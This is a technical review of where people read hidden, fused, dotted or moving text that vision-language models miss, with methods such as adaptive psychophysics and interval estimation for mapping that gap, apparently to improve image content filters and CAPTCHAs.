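For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the copies are 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 pixels wide. Together they have about 349,000 pixels, about a third of the 1,049,000 in the original. Processing them takes much less computation than enlarging a picture to find small print, since doubling its width and height quadruples the pixels.

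Using several copies of different sizes is safer than using one because the best size varies. In Liu and colleagues' tests on HC-Bench, a width of 85 pixels was best for text and 40 for objects. The text score at 32 pixels was half the score at 85. If each copy is half as wide as the one before, any width between the largest and smallest is within a factor of about 1.4 of a copy's width.

The amount of computation needed depends on how the model receives the copies. Liu and colleagues measured it for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images of 512 by 512 pixels.

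| What the model receives | Input tokens | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 384 | 139 ms |
| One 40-pixel copy only | 85 | 84 ms |
| Original and three filtered copies, in one request | 1,400 | 374 ms |
| Seven versions, in separate requests | 2,688 | 1,126 ms |

The method with seven versions comes from *Now You See the Hate* (2026), a paper on finding hateful messages hidden in pictures. Its three filtered copies used many tokens because the method places each on a white canvas as large as the original, which cancels the reduction from shrinking. Checking the original and one 40-pixel copy in separate requests would take 469 tokens, 22% more than the original alone. It would take 60% longer if the requests ran one after the other, because each has some fixed overhead.

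Sending both versions in the same request can make a model worse at other tasks. When Peng and colleagues added a copy at one-eighth scale, Qwen3.5-9B's SquintBench score rose from 26.5 to 59.0, but its score on AI2D, a test of questions about diagrams, fell from 86.7 to 52.4. Its score on a document test hardly changed. Sending the versions in separate requests should avoid this problem, and the filter could then flag a picture if either version contained harmful text.

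Extra checks also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave 40-pixel copies of 10,000 ordinary photographs to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a prompt that described a hidden animal or object but allowed the answer "none". The model reported something hidden in 10.5% of them. A neutral request for a transcript might produce fewer false reports, and a falsely reported animal would not trigger a filter that acted only on harmful words.

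A small copy won't recover all hidden text. On Liu and colleagues' pictures of hidden words, a 40-pixel copy gave 82.9% accuracy when the words were most visible and 9.1% when they were faintest. People may not be able to read the faintest words either, since Li and colleagues found similarly faint content imperceptible. Some of the accuracy also comes from guessing familiar words. When Liu and colleagues rearranged the letters of real words into meaningless strings, accuracy with the small copy fell by 34.8 points, so a filter would probably do worse on names and web addresses than on ordinary words.

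As an alternative to shrinking the image, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to recover the hidden pattern before the image goes to the VLM. This adds only 7 milliseconds and raised accuracy on hidden shapes to 60.2%, from 19.4% with a 40-pixel copy. For words the improvement was smaller, from 53.6% to 61.6%. But the network's accuracy depends on how the pictures were generated, and with one unfamiliar generator it fell to 4.8% on shapes. Shrinking needs no training and doesn't depend on a particular generator, so it is easier to add to an existing filter.

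## Broken, fused, dotted and moving letters

Reading a smaller copy can help when letters are whole and finer detail gets in the way, but it can't restore missing strokes or separate overlapping letters. To read such text, people rely on perceptual grouping, in which the visual system joins separate marks into one shape. Gestalt psychologists began describing the rules of grouping about a century ago. Under one rule, called closure, people complete a familiar shape when part of it is hidden. They also join marks that have similar colours or move together.

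A model that is good at one kind of grouping may be bad at another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with people on four grouping tasks. A model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another (correlations from 0.15 to 0.62). Accuracy also poorly predicted how human-like a model was. On silhouettes of objects, 34 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those had error patterns that matched people's as closely as people's match each other's. A filter's accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence about which broken lettering it will miss.

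### Missing strokes and fused characters

*Visible Yet Unreadable* tests two ways of altering text. The researchers cut up the characters in 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters. They also took 100 eight-letter English words and printed the two halves of each word over each other in different colours. They report that ten people read everything correctly. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, read almost none of the idioms. Of the 27 combinations of model and prompt, 24 scored 1.5% or less, and the best scored 5.2%. The best result on the English words was about 20%, from GPT-5.

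Some models recognized parts of the text. Qwen2-VL-7B never got a whole idiom right, but its answers were on average up to 24.4% similar to the correct text, about the score for getting one character in four right. Some English words were also much easier for the models than others, although people noticed no difference. The models got "keyboard" right in 55.6% of attempts and "hardware" in none.

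A better prompt might raise the English scores. The more detailed of the two prompts described the halves as "diagonally fused", which doesn't match the coloured overlays in the paper, and didn't mention colour. Testing the models on each half separately would have shown whether the overlap was the only problem, but the paper reports no such test.

*GestaltBench* covers more kinds of grouping and newer models. Its 2,813 test pictures fall into 12 families. The 11 models, which include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 18.68% across the families, and the best model overall, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69%. Seven people averaged 66.43% on a sample of the pictures. On 800 ordinary animal photographs used as a control, the models averaged 78.39%, so they could usually name an animal when it was plainly visible.

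The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the families.

| What the picture contains | People | Best model | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese phrases with hidden strokes | 62.9 | 78.1 | 28.6 |
| Chinese idioms fused into one character, easier set | 62.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chinese idioms fused into one character, harder set | 42.9 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Phrases split between letters and their shadow | 77.1 | 78.5 | 30.1 |
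| Mirrored text | 37.1 | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Figures in coloured dots | 65.7 | 46.6 | 23.9 |
| Animals drawn with typed symbols | 68.6 | 47.4 | 14.5 |
| Animals in black and white patches | 71.4 | 88.2 | 76.6 |

The other four families are abstract portraits and scenes that hide words, phrases or animals. People scored between 57.1% and 88.6% on these, and no model scored above 17.5%.

The best model beat people in four families: mirrored text, hidden strokes, black and white patches and, by a small margin, phrases split between letters and shadow. On the black and white patches, even the average model beat people. But the best model differed between families, and an operator usually has to choose one. GPT-4o recognized the most animals drawn with typed symbols but read none of the phrases with hidden strokes, while GLM-5V-Turbo read 60% of those phrases and recognized none of the animals. Newer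 versions weren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 averaged 22.25% and GPT-5.5 averaged 15.57%.

The wording of the questions doesn't explain the gap between people and models. Three models answered one set of 60 questions in exactly the form that people had received, and scored 18% to 30%. The two people who answered that set scored 66.67%.

The researchers also built a trial CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Each of its 16 challenges showed nine pictures and asked for every one that contained a particular word or animal. Seven people solved 66.07% of the challenges on average, and three models averaged 20.83%. The models succeeded only on animals in black and white patches, where they averaged 83.3% and people 57.1%. Words hidden in scenes worked best as a test, since people solved 96.4% of those challenges and the models solved none, but there were only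 four of them. The three models also failed every challenge with animals drawn in typed symbols, but the researchers didn't include GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the two models that had done best on those animals, in the trial.

### Dots and typed symbols

The plates opticians use to test for colour blindness show a number made of coloured dots among dots of other colours. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to name the numbers on 500 generated plates of this kind. The best, GPT-4o-mini, got 34.4% right, and seven of the nine got less than 10%. Twenty people without colour blindness averaged 89% on a sample of ten plates.

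The researchers then removed the background dots, leaving only the number, still made of separate dots. GPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 96.2%, and the largest Qwen2-VL model's from 3.6% to 91.6%. These models can join dots into a digit, but they have trouble separating the digit's dots from those in the background.

Yes-or-no questions hid the failure. When Ling and colleagues asked whether a plate contained a particular number, the largest Qwen2-VL model answered yes 96.6% of the time when the number was correct and about 92% of the time when it was wrong. Claude 3 Haiku nearly always answered no. A filter that relies on a one-word verdict could hide the same failure.

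*ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) used similar pictures for nine tasks, including counting shapes and comparing their sizes. Ten people averaged 88.4%, and the best unmodified model, GPT-4o, scored 20.4%. On the task closest to reading, recognizing a word, a three-digit number or an animal, people scored 89.7% and GPT-4o scored 19.0%.

The gap is smaller on the colour-dot plates in *GestaltBench*, where people scored 65.7% and the best model scored 46.6%. The researchers collected those plates online, so the models may have seen some of them, or very similar ones, during training.

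ASCII art builds pictures out of typed characters, and a model can read the characters correctly but miss what they depict. In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 drawings by human artists and asked models to choose from a list what each one showed. Given the drawings as images, GPT-5 got 87.81% right, and the best open model, CogVLM2, got 67.80%. Three people averaged 98.33% on samples of 100 drawings.

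Among the open models, those that did better on OCR tests tended to do worse on ASCII art. Jia and colleagues think that developers have trained recent models so heavily to read small text that the models now overlook the larger shape. In support of this, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 34.83% to 52.32% when it received the drawings at very low resolution, which blurs the individual characters. The drawings show objects, because the researchers removed any words from them, and *GestaltBench* used animals, so neither study measures how well models read large letters built out of small ones.

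### Letters visible only in motion

People can also see a shape that no single frame of a video contains. If the dots inside a letter drift one way and the dots around it drift the other way, the letter is visible only while the video plays. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses 451 videos made this way, 210 of which show words. Six people typed what they saw and got 98.9% of the words right. Every model scored zero, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B.

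How well people read this text depends heavily on the frame rate. In a smaller test, three participants read words with 95.8% accuracy at 20 or 30 frames a second, 35.8% at 10, and zero at one. A filter that checks one frame a second would therefore miss this text however good its model was, and so would a human moderator who looked at the same frames. But low frame rates don't fully explain the models' failure, because the four models in this test also scored zero at 30 frames a second.

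Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, turned the effect into a CAPTCHA with 600 challenges. A third of the challenges show a random string of four characters, and the rest show rotating objects or human movements. Thirty people, choosing from six answers, were right 99.6% of the time and made no mistakes on the text. AI agents that controlled a web browser scored between 13.8% and 20.8%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the moving background, the agents read between 79% and 100% of the text.

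The comparison with people is not quite fair. The agents worked from screenshots, and the designers had deliberately made every single frame unreadable. Zhang and colleagues also gave models the videos directly, at 10 frames a second, and the best result on text was 21.5%. That is a better test, but people saw the videos at 30 frames a second. In the videos by Upadhyay and colleagues, people missed most words at 10 frames a second. Showing people the same sampled frames as the models would show how much of the gap comes from the sampling.

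Current models have trouble with motion in general. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people and eight models had to name the direction of a camera's movement, again from six options. People were right 98% of the time, while the models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Software designed to use motion can also fail. *GenMatter* (2026) reports that the output of FlowSAM, a program that uses motion to find objects in video, had almost no correlation with where people saw objects in moving dots. The paper's own model, built to group dots into objects, came closer to human judgements.

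Fairly old software can make some of this text readable to models. Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard method to calculate how each part of the picture was moving, then drew the boundaries between different motions onto the frames. Accuracy on words rose from zero to 51% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from zero to 56% for GPT-4o. An operator could add this step to a video filter without changing the model, although the filter would still miss nearly half of the words.

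### Why models fail

With no other dots in the background, GPT-4o read digits made of separate dots, and the browser agents read most text made of moving dots. The models' main difficulty is therefore working out which marks belong together when others are mixed in, rather than joining separate marks.

The Chinese results in *GestaltBench* fit this account. Gemini 3.5 Flash read 78.1% of phrases with hidden strokes but only 1.0% of the easier fused idioms and 7.7% of the harder ones. In a fused idiom, strokes from several characters share the same space, and a reader has to decide which character each stroke belongs to. *Visible Yet Unreadable* suggests that models lack a mechanism for this. The gap in scores supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the pictures also differ in lettering style and in how much the artist distorted the characters. It also doesn't show whether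 the models' design rules out such a mechanism or they just haven't learned one.

Some researchers blame the way models process images. A patch can contain pieces of several letters, and Zhang and colleagues suggest in *ChromouVQA* that large patches blur the faint colour differences in dotted pictures. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) argue that the vision encoder processes the picture before the model considers the question, so it can't look more closely at the part that matters. They tested four models that could read every letter in three long strings. When a red oval surrounded one letter, the models named it correctly only 79% of the time on average. The result fits their explanation, but they didn't test a model that receives the question first.

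Retraining is a stronger test of whether patches are to blame, because it can leave the patches unchanged. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 12,000 ASCII drawings. Retraining only the vision encoder raised the model's score from 34.83% to 75.48%, almost as much as retraining the whole model. Retraining only the language part raised it to 35.99%. The patches must have contained enough information, and the encoder had not learned to use it.

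Training also helps models with coloured dots, but it improves reading less than the headline number suggests. In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,800 dotted pictures, each paired with a plain silhouette of the same figure. A contrastive objective trained the encoder to represent both pictures in a pair similarly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | All nine tasks | Recognizing a word, number or animal |
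|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Questions and answers only | 31.7 | 21.6 |
| Questions and answers, plus matching to silhouettes | 61.0 | 47.7 |
| Matching to silhouettes only | 59.5 | 48.1 |

Matching to silhouettes adjusts only the encoder, and it worked about as well alone as the combination did. This agrees with the ASCII results, and with the hidden text in SquintBench, where retraining the encoder also helped far more than retraining the language model. But the retrained model still recognized only about half of the words, numbers and animals. Its overall score is higher mainly because it improved so much at counting and comparing sizes. The test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures, so the model may have learned how those pictures look rather than a general skill.

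Showing a model one or two solved examples in the prompt is much less effective than training it. When Ling and colleagues tried this with three Qwen models, the models got slightly worse at naming the numbers.

Training has not yet worked for motion. Upadhyay and colleagues trained two VLMs on 400 of their videos, and both still scored zero. They conclude that the models' architecture can't extract the information. Four hundred videos is a small training set compared with the thousands of pictures in the other two studies, so this failure alone is weak evidence. A simpler experiment supports their conclusion better. They trained two vision models, one of them designed for video, on the single task of detecting whether a clip contained a moving figure, and both stayed at chance.

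Models may also guess a likely answer instead of reading the picture. In the motion tests, Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video showed. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, telling Claude Opus 4.1 that the fused characters formed an idiom lowered the similarity of its answers from 15.5% to 1.8%, perhaps because it guessed a familiar idiom and dropped the characters it had recognized. The same hint raised the share of idioms GPT-5 got completely right from zero to 5.0%. Guessing probably affects which wrong answer a model gives more than whether it fails. If guessing were the main cause of failure, retraining the language part on ASCII art should have helped more than it did. Knowledge of common phrases may even be why some models do so well when strokes are missing.

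Athreya and Malladi tested 15 encoders directly, as well as seven small open VLMs. The VLMs were worse than the encoders at grouping by similarity, and most did no better than guessing at grouping by colour. Some information that an encoder extracts may therefore never reach the answer, so encoders may not explain every failure.

The best explanation for these failures depends on the kind of text. Lack of training explains much of the failure on coloured dots and ASCII art. For moving text, the likely causes are discarded frames and poor comparison of the frames that remain. The cause is least clear for fused and overlapping letters, because neither *Visible Yet Unreadable* nor *GestaltBench* retrained a model on them.

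### How well people really read these pictures

The perfect human score in *Visible Yet Unreadable* deserves caution. The methods section promises confidence intervals and an analysis of which items people confused, but the results give only "100%", repeated for every model. The paper doesn't state how long people could look or whether they knew that each picture contained an idiom or an eight-letter word. It says the English words were sampled from a standard lexicon, but the examples include "checksum", "dendrite", "synapses" and "neuronal", which look hand-picked. It also discloses that AI tools, under human supervision, drafted much of the text and did most of the work of running the experiments. People in general would probably score below 100% on a random selection of fused words, though none of this means the models can read the pictures.

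*GestaltBench* also includes fused idioms, but people correctly read only 62.9% of the easier set and 42.9% of the harder one. The two studies fused the characters differently, so these figures don't contradict the 100%, but they show that fusing characters can make text hard for people too.

Screening raises human scores in several of these studies. *GestaltBench* removed pictures that its screeners judged unrecognizable to people, and kept only about 40% of the animals drawn with typed symbols or in black and white patches. Jia and colleagues also had people remove unrecognizable drawings before measuring human accuracy. Screening is reasonable for testing whether models can see what people can, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how often people can read broken text in general. Even after screening, people missed a third of the *GestaltBench* sample, and nobody solved 13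 of its 120 items. The screeners may have found the pictures easier because they knew the answers.

The samples are small, too. Each human score in the *GestaltBench* table is based on only 35 answers, so the best model's small lead on phrases split between letters and shadow could easily be due to chance. The 89% in *ColorBlindnessEval* comes from twenty people but only ten plates. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assumed that people would score 100% on their tasks and compared the models with that figure.

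Text falls in the human-only zone if people read at least 90% of it and a model reads at most 10%. Moving text is the strongest candidate, since people typed 98.9% of the words correctly and the models none, but it qualifies only when played at about 20 frames a second or more. The fused idioms in *Visible Yet Unreadable* also qualify if their human score is right, but the overlapping English words don't qualify for GPT-5, which read about 20% of them. Colour-dot plates narrowly miss the human cut-off in both dedicated studies. No *GestaltBench* family meets that cut-off on average, though nearly everyone may be able to read some of the individual pictures.

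## How to measure and map the gap

Most results so far compare people and models at only one or two settings, such as the two picture sizes in DecoyBench. An operator who wants to know which text a particular filter misses has to vary the lettering in small steps and test people and the filter on the same pictures.

The operator first chooses which properties of the lettering to vary, such as letter height, contrast, blur, letter spacing and background noise, and keeps everything else constant. Harmless words are enough, because the test measures only whether the text can be read. Each person should see each phrase only once, because someone who has read it in a clear picture will recognize it in a poor one.

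Viewing time, distance and zoom also need a fixed rule, which for a safety filter means unlimited time and free zooming.

For the filter, the operator records the model version, the resizing steps and the exact prompt. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested 25 wordings of the same question about the same kind of pattern, and the models' measured sensitivity changed with the wording. The InternVL2.5 models were among the least consistent, and LLaVA-1.5 was steadier. A map made with one prompt may therefore be wrong for a filter that uses another.

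### Two curves and the gap between them

For a property such as letter height, a logistic curve is a common choice:

P(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

P(x) is the share of text an observer reads correctly at height x, m is the height at which that share is 50%, and b is the steepness of the curve. Fitting software looks for the values of m and b that make the recorded answers most probable.

*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* fits this curve to both people and classifiers. The classifiers return probabilities, so the researchers drew one random answer per picture from them and repeated the draw once for each human participant. The repeats all come from the same model, so they don't add evidence the way extra people do.

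Rearranging the formula gives the two heights that matter for a human-only zone:

90% point = m + 2.2 ÷ b

10% point = m − 2.2 ÷ b

where 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9. The gap at each height is

gap(x) = P(x) for people − P(x) for the model

The invented reader from the first section read 50% of letters at 6 pixels and 90% at 8, so b is 2.2 ÷ 2 = 1.1. The invented model read 10% at 9 pixels and 50% at 12, so its b is 2.2 ÷ 3 = 0.73. The table shows both curves.

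| Letter height, pixels | People | Model | Gap | In the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50.0% | 1.2% | 0.49 | no |
| 8 | 90.0% | 5.1% | 0.85 | yes |
| 8.5 | 94.0% | 7.2% | 0.87 | yes |
| 9 | 96.4% | 10.0% | 0.86 | yes |
| 10 | 98.8% | 18.8% | 0.80 | no |
| 12 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 0.50 | no |

A map should give human and model accuracy as well as the difference between them, because a large gap alone does not put a condition in the zone. At 10 pixels, for example, the gap is still 0.80, but the model reads nearly a fifth of the text.

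Real curves rarely run from exactly 0% to 100%. People mistype words they have read, and observers sometimes guess correctly. A fuller formula allows for this:

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) × F(x)

where F(x) is the logistic curve above, g is the guess rate and l is the lapse rate, the share of errors that remain however clear the text is. If the invented reader mistypes 5% of answers, the 90% point moves from 8 pixels to 8.6, and the zone shrinks from 1 pixel to about 0.4. With a lapse rate of 10%, the curve never reaches 90% and the zone disappears, although the reader's eyesight hasn't changed.

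Guessing inflates low scores on multiple-choice tests. With six options, a model that guesses at random gets about 17% right on average, which keeps it above the 10% mark, so typed transcripts are better.

### Why a full grid is too large

An operator can test every level of one property, but five properties at five levels each give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 combinations, or 62,500 trials at 20 per combination. At five seconds a picture, people would need about 87 hours to read them all. A sixth property with five levels would raise that to about 434 hours.

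Wang and Simoncelli (2008) point out in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* that testing every combination of a high and a low value for N properties takes 2^N samples. For 20 properties, that is over a million. If every pixel counts as a property, no experiment can cover all the combinations.

Most trials in a full grid are also wasted, because in many combinations people and the model both read the text or both fail. Model trials are usually much cheaper than human ones, so it makes sense to run the model first and show people only the conditions in which it reads about 10% or less. If those make up a tenth of the grid, the number of human trials falls to 6,250.

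### Adaptive methods for one property

An adaptive method uses the answers so far to choose the next picture. The best known is QUEST (Watson and Pelli, 1983), which assumes the shape of the psychometric curve and searches only for its position. After each answer, it recalculates the probability of every candidate threshold and shows the next picture at the most probable one. King-Smith et al. (1994) describe this rule for this whole family of methods.

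Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 6, 8 or 10 pixels, and the curve is as steep as the invented reader's. The person is shown a letter 8 pixels tall and reads it. The chance of that was 90% if the threshold is 6 pixels, 50% if it is 8 and 10% if it is 10. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the third column. The next letter is 6 pixels tall, and the person gets it wrong.

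| Candidate threshold | At the start | After reading 8 pixels | After missing 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 33% | 60% | 45% |
| 8 pixels | 33% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 pixels | 33% | 7% | 10% |

Two answers have nearly ruled out 10 pixels. A real run uses a much finer list of candidates and more trials. *Processing of translational, radial and rotational optic flow in older adults* stopped at 64 trials, citing earlier evidence that this many gives reliable thresholds in most circumstances.

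The assumed shape of the curve is a weak point. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* fixed the steepness at 3.5 and the lapse rate at 1%, then used QUEST to find the concentration at which people identify an odor 80% of the time. An operator could aim for 90% in the same way, but the estimate of the 90% point will be wrong if the real curve is shallower than the assumed one.

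The accuracy of the DecoyBench models on shaded phrases must rise and then fall as the picture grows. They read nearly all the phrases at 64 pixels and almost none at 512, and no model could read them from a picture a few pixels wide. It is therefore a mistake to assume that accuracy only rises with picture size.

Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated this kind of observer with 60 to 120 trials. The median error in the threshold was more than 4,000% when the methods assumed a rising curve and below 5% when they allowed for a fall. At 120 trials, the best two methods did no worse when they allowed for a fall, even if the simulated observer's accuracy only rose, so there is little reason to assume a rising curve.

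For ordinary rising curves, Chopin and colleagues report that adaptive methods beat a fixed set of levels by an order of magnitude. This holds for systematic error, which was 11 times smaller with their two best methods at 60 trials. The spread of the estimates improved less, by a factor of 3.6 at 120 trials. The researchers fixed the lapse rate when fitting the curves, and acknowledge that letting it vary would have reduced the fixed-level method's error.

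Adaptive methods tend to neglect lapses. *QUEST+* (2017) extends QUEST to any number of stimulus properties and curve parameters, but *ALINE* (2025) reports that it did relatively badly when the goal was to measure guess and lapse rates, because it chose stimuli mainly to measure threshold and steepness. Newer work often focuses on the same two parameters. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026), for example, scores methods only on threshold and steepness. Whether a human-only zone exists can depend on the lapse rate, so the operator should include a few dozen pictures with large, clear text and count the errors.

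### Searching for a boundary

When several properties vary at once, the combinations that give 90% accuracy form a boundary. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to find such a boundary from right-or-wrong answers. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates accuracy at untested combinations from the results at nearby ones, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The model works on a scale where 50% accuracy is 0, 90% is 1.28 and 10% is −1.28.

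An older rule, the straddle, gives each candidate a score:

score = 1.96 × uncertainty − distance from the boundary

In a search for the 90% boundary, a combination with an estimate of 1.4 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.39 − 0.12 = 0.27. A combination with an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8 is further from the boundary, but it scores 1.57 − 0.78 = 0.79 because its estimate is much less certain, so it is tested next.

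The straddle worked well in a simulated problem with two properties, but with eight it did worse than scattering the trials evenly. Uncertainty is highest at the extremes of the tested range, so rules based only on the candidate itself keep choosing trials there. In a problem with six properties, one such rule placed 99% of its trials near an edge, compared with 47% for even scattering.

The rules that worked best in the larger problems look ahead. For each candidate, they calculate how the whole map would change after a right answer and after a wrong one, and weight the two changes by their probabilities. They then choose the candidate that would change the map most usefully. The calculation usually took less than a second per trial, fast enough for an experiment with people.

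Letham and colleagues also used a real visual task with eight properties. One of the researchers completed 1,000 trials, judging where a pattern appeared in each. A grid with five levels per property and 20 trials per cell would have needed 7.8 million trials. The team fitted a statistical model to the answers and compared the search rules on responses simulated from it, so the comparison is based on one person's answers to a task that didn't involve text. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies boundary search to the similar question of which visual changes people fail to notice.

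To map a human-only zone, the operator needs the 90% boundary for people and the 10% boundary for the vision model. The two statistical models can give the probability that a combination is in the zone. On their scale, the boundaries are at 1.28 and −1.28. Suppose the estimate for people is 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.4, and the estimate for the vision model is −2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The probability that people are above 1.28 is 96%, and the probability that the vision model is below −1.28 is 92%. If the errors are independent, the combination has a 0.96 × 0.92 = 88% chance of being in the zone. Unlike a sharp outline, a map of these probabilities distinguishes conditions with strong evidence from those that nobody has tested nearby.

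### Pictures on which observers disagree

Another way to need fewer human trials is to focus on pictures that two models treat differently. In maximum differentiation competition, Wang and Simoncelli hold one model's output constant and generate two pictures, one that makes the other model's output as high as possible and one that makes it as low as possible. People then compare the two pictures.

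Their simplest example compares two models of the contrast between a square and its background. One defines contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. A square of brightness 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 both differ by 20, so the difference model rates them equal. The ratio model rates them 2 and 0.25. If people see much more contrast in one than in the other, the difference model is wrong, but the ratio model could still fail on another pair.

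In Wang and Simoncelli's main experiment, five people compared 200 pairs of pictures made to separate two measures of image quality. The pictures exposed faults in both measures, but the simpler measure's were more serious. The researchers also warn that a failed search means little, because the search can get stuck before it finds the most revealing pair.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, apply the idea to recognition. For models A and B and the digits 3 and 7, they score an image by the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 3, one minus A's probability for 7, B's probability for 7, and one minus B's probability for 3. If A gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, while B gives 0.80 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, the score is 0.80. They counted an image with a score of 0.75 as controversial. A person can't agree with both models about such an image, so any answer is evidence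 against at least one of them.

The zone rule has the same form, with people as one of the observers. Requiring human accuracy of at least 0.9 and model accuracy of at most 0.1 is the same as requiring

smaller of (human accuracy, 1 − model accuracy) ≥ 0.9

Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When both models were conventional classifiers, the controversial pictures were often meaningless to people. Meaningless pictures reveal faults in the models, but they can't be part of a human-only zone. An operator who generated pictures this way could therefore waste many human trials.

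Choosing from existing images suits a defender better. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) searches a large unlabelled collection for images on which classifiers disagree, and has people label only those. An operator could run the filter and a different text-recognition program on ordinary uploads, then send the images on which they disagree to human readers. Text that both programs miss produces no disagreement, though, and an operator most needs to find the weaknesses that many models share. The human readers should therefore also see a random sample of images on which the programs agree.

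### A map of corrupted CAPTCHAs

Uppur, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) produced something close to a map of this gap in *Improving CAPTCHA Robustness via Controlled Image Corruptions*. They applied seven kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to pictures of distorted text. Two VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, tried to read the pictures, and 23 people aged 20 to 25 read 20 pictures each. On uncorrupted pictures, people scored 100% and the models 90%. The table gives accuracy for some of the 35 combinations of corruption and severity, with the gap in percentage points.

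| Corruption and severity | People | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Motion blur, 3 | 90.9% | 62.5% | 28.4 |
| Motion blur, 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 66.7 |
| Motion blur, 5 | 87.0% | 25.0% | 62.0 |
| Snow, 5 | 100% | 37.5% | 62.5 |
| Zoom blur, 5 | 65.2% | 25.0% | 40.2 |
| Shot noise, 5 | 58.3% | 37.5% | 20.8 |
| Elastic warping, 4 | 72.7% | 62.5% | 10.2 |

Motion blur at severity 4 has the largest gap in the study. But the models scored at least 25% on all 35 combinations, so none meets the 10% limit for a human-only zone.

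The combined scores also don't show how the two models differ. A joint accuracy of 25% could mean that each model read a quarter of the pictures, or that one read half and the other none. In the second case, the text might be in the zone only for the model that read none.

Uppur and colleagues also tried Tesseract, the older OCR program, which scored about 0% even on uncorrupted pictures. Ordinary CAPTCHAs are already in the zone for Tesseract, so we can't learn more about its limits by adding corruption. Subramanian and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured how much noise it takes to bring a network down to 50%. Of their 88 networks, 12 were below 50% before any noise and had to be left out. Rescaling each network's scores to its own starting accuracy would have kept them in, but made the results incomparable between networks.

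### How few trials support each cell

The 23 people gave 460 answers in total, or about 13 for each of the 36 conditions, including the uncorrupted one. The paper doesn't give the exact number for each condition, but it can be estimated from the percentages. A score of 91.7% matches 11 correct answers out of 12, and most of the model scores are multiples of one-eighth. For motion blur at severity 4, people therefore probably got 11 out of 12 right and the models got 2 out of 8.

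The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of trials. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails on small tests. At 0% or 100%, the margin is zero, as if the result were certain. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older alternative that standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one.

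The Wilson interval for 11 out of 12 is 65% to 99%, and the interval for 2 out of 8 is 7% to 59%. Combining them gives a gap of about 23 to 86 percentage points. People almost certainly did better than the models on these pictures, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

Perfect scores need the same caution. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, explains the rule of three: if something hasn't happened in n trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Twenty correct answers out of 20 therefore allow a failure rate near 15%, and 12 out of 12 allow one above 20%. By this rule, it takes about 30 correct answers in a row to establish that people read at least 90%, or 46 answers if one is wrong. It also takes about 30 failures in a row to establish that the model reads at most 10%. Even the grid of 62,500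 trials would have too few per cell to confirm any single cell by itself.

Those figures assume independent answers. With 120 pictures spread over 36 conditions, each condition has only three or four pictures, so several people probably read the same ones. A common correction is

effective answers = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of answers per picture and r is the correlation between answers to the same picture. If 12 answers come from three pictures and r is 0.5, they are worth only 12 ÷ 2.5 = 4.8 independent ones. More pictures would help more than more readers.

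Picking out the largest of 35 gaps also exaggerates it, because chance probably inflated the gap in that cell. Fitting a curve to all five severities reduces this problem. If each motion-blur cell has eight model answers, the best-fitting logistic curve puts the models at about 35% at severity 4, not 25%, which cuts the gap to 56 points. The curve reaches 10% only at about severity 5.5, beyond the end of the scale, and people were already below 90% at severity 5. The curve is rough because the severity numbers are only labels, but it shows no sign of a human-only zone for motion blur.

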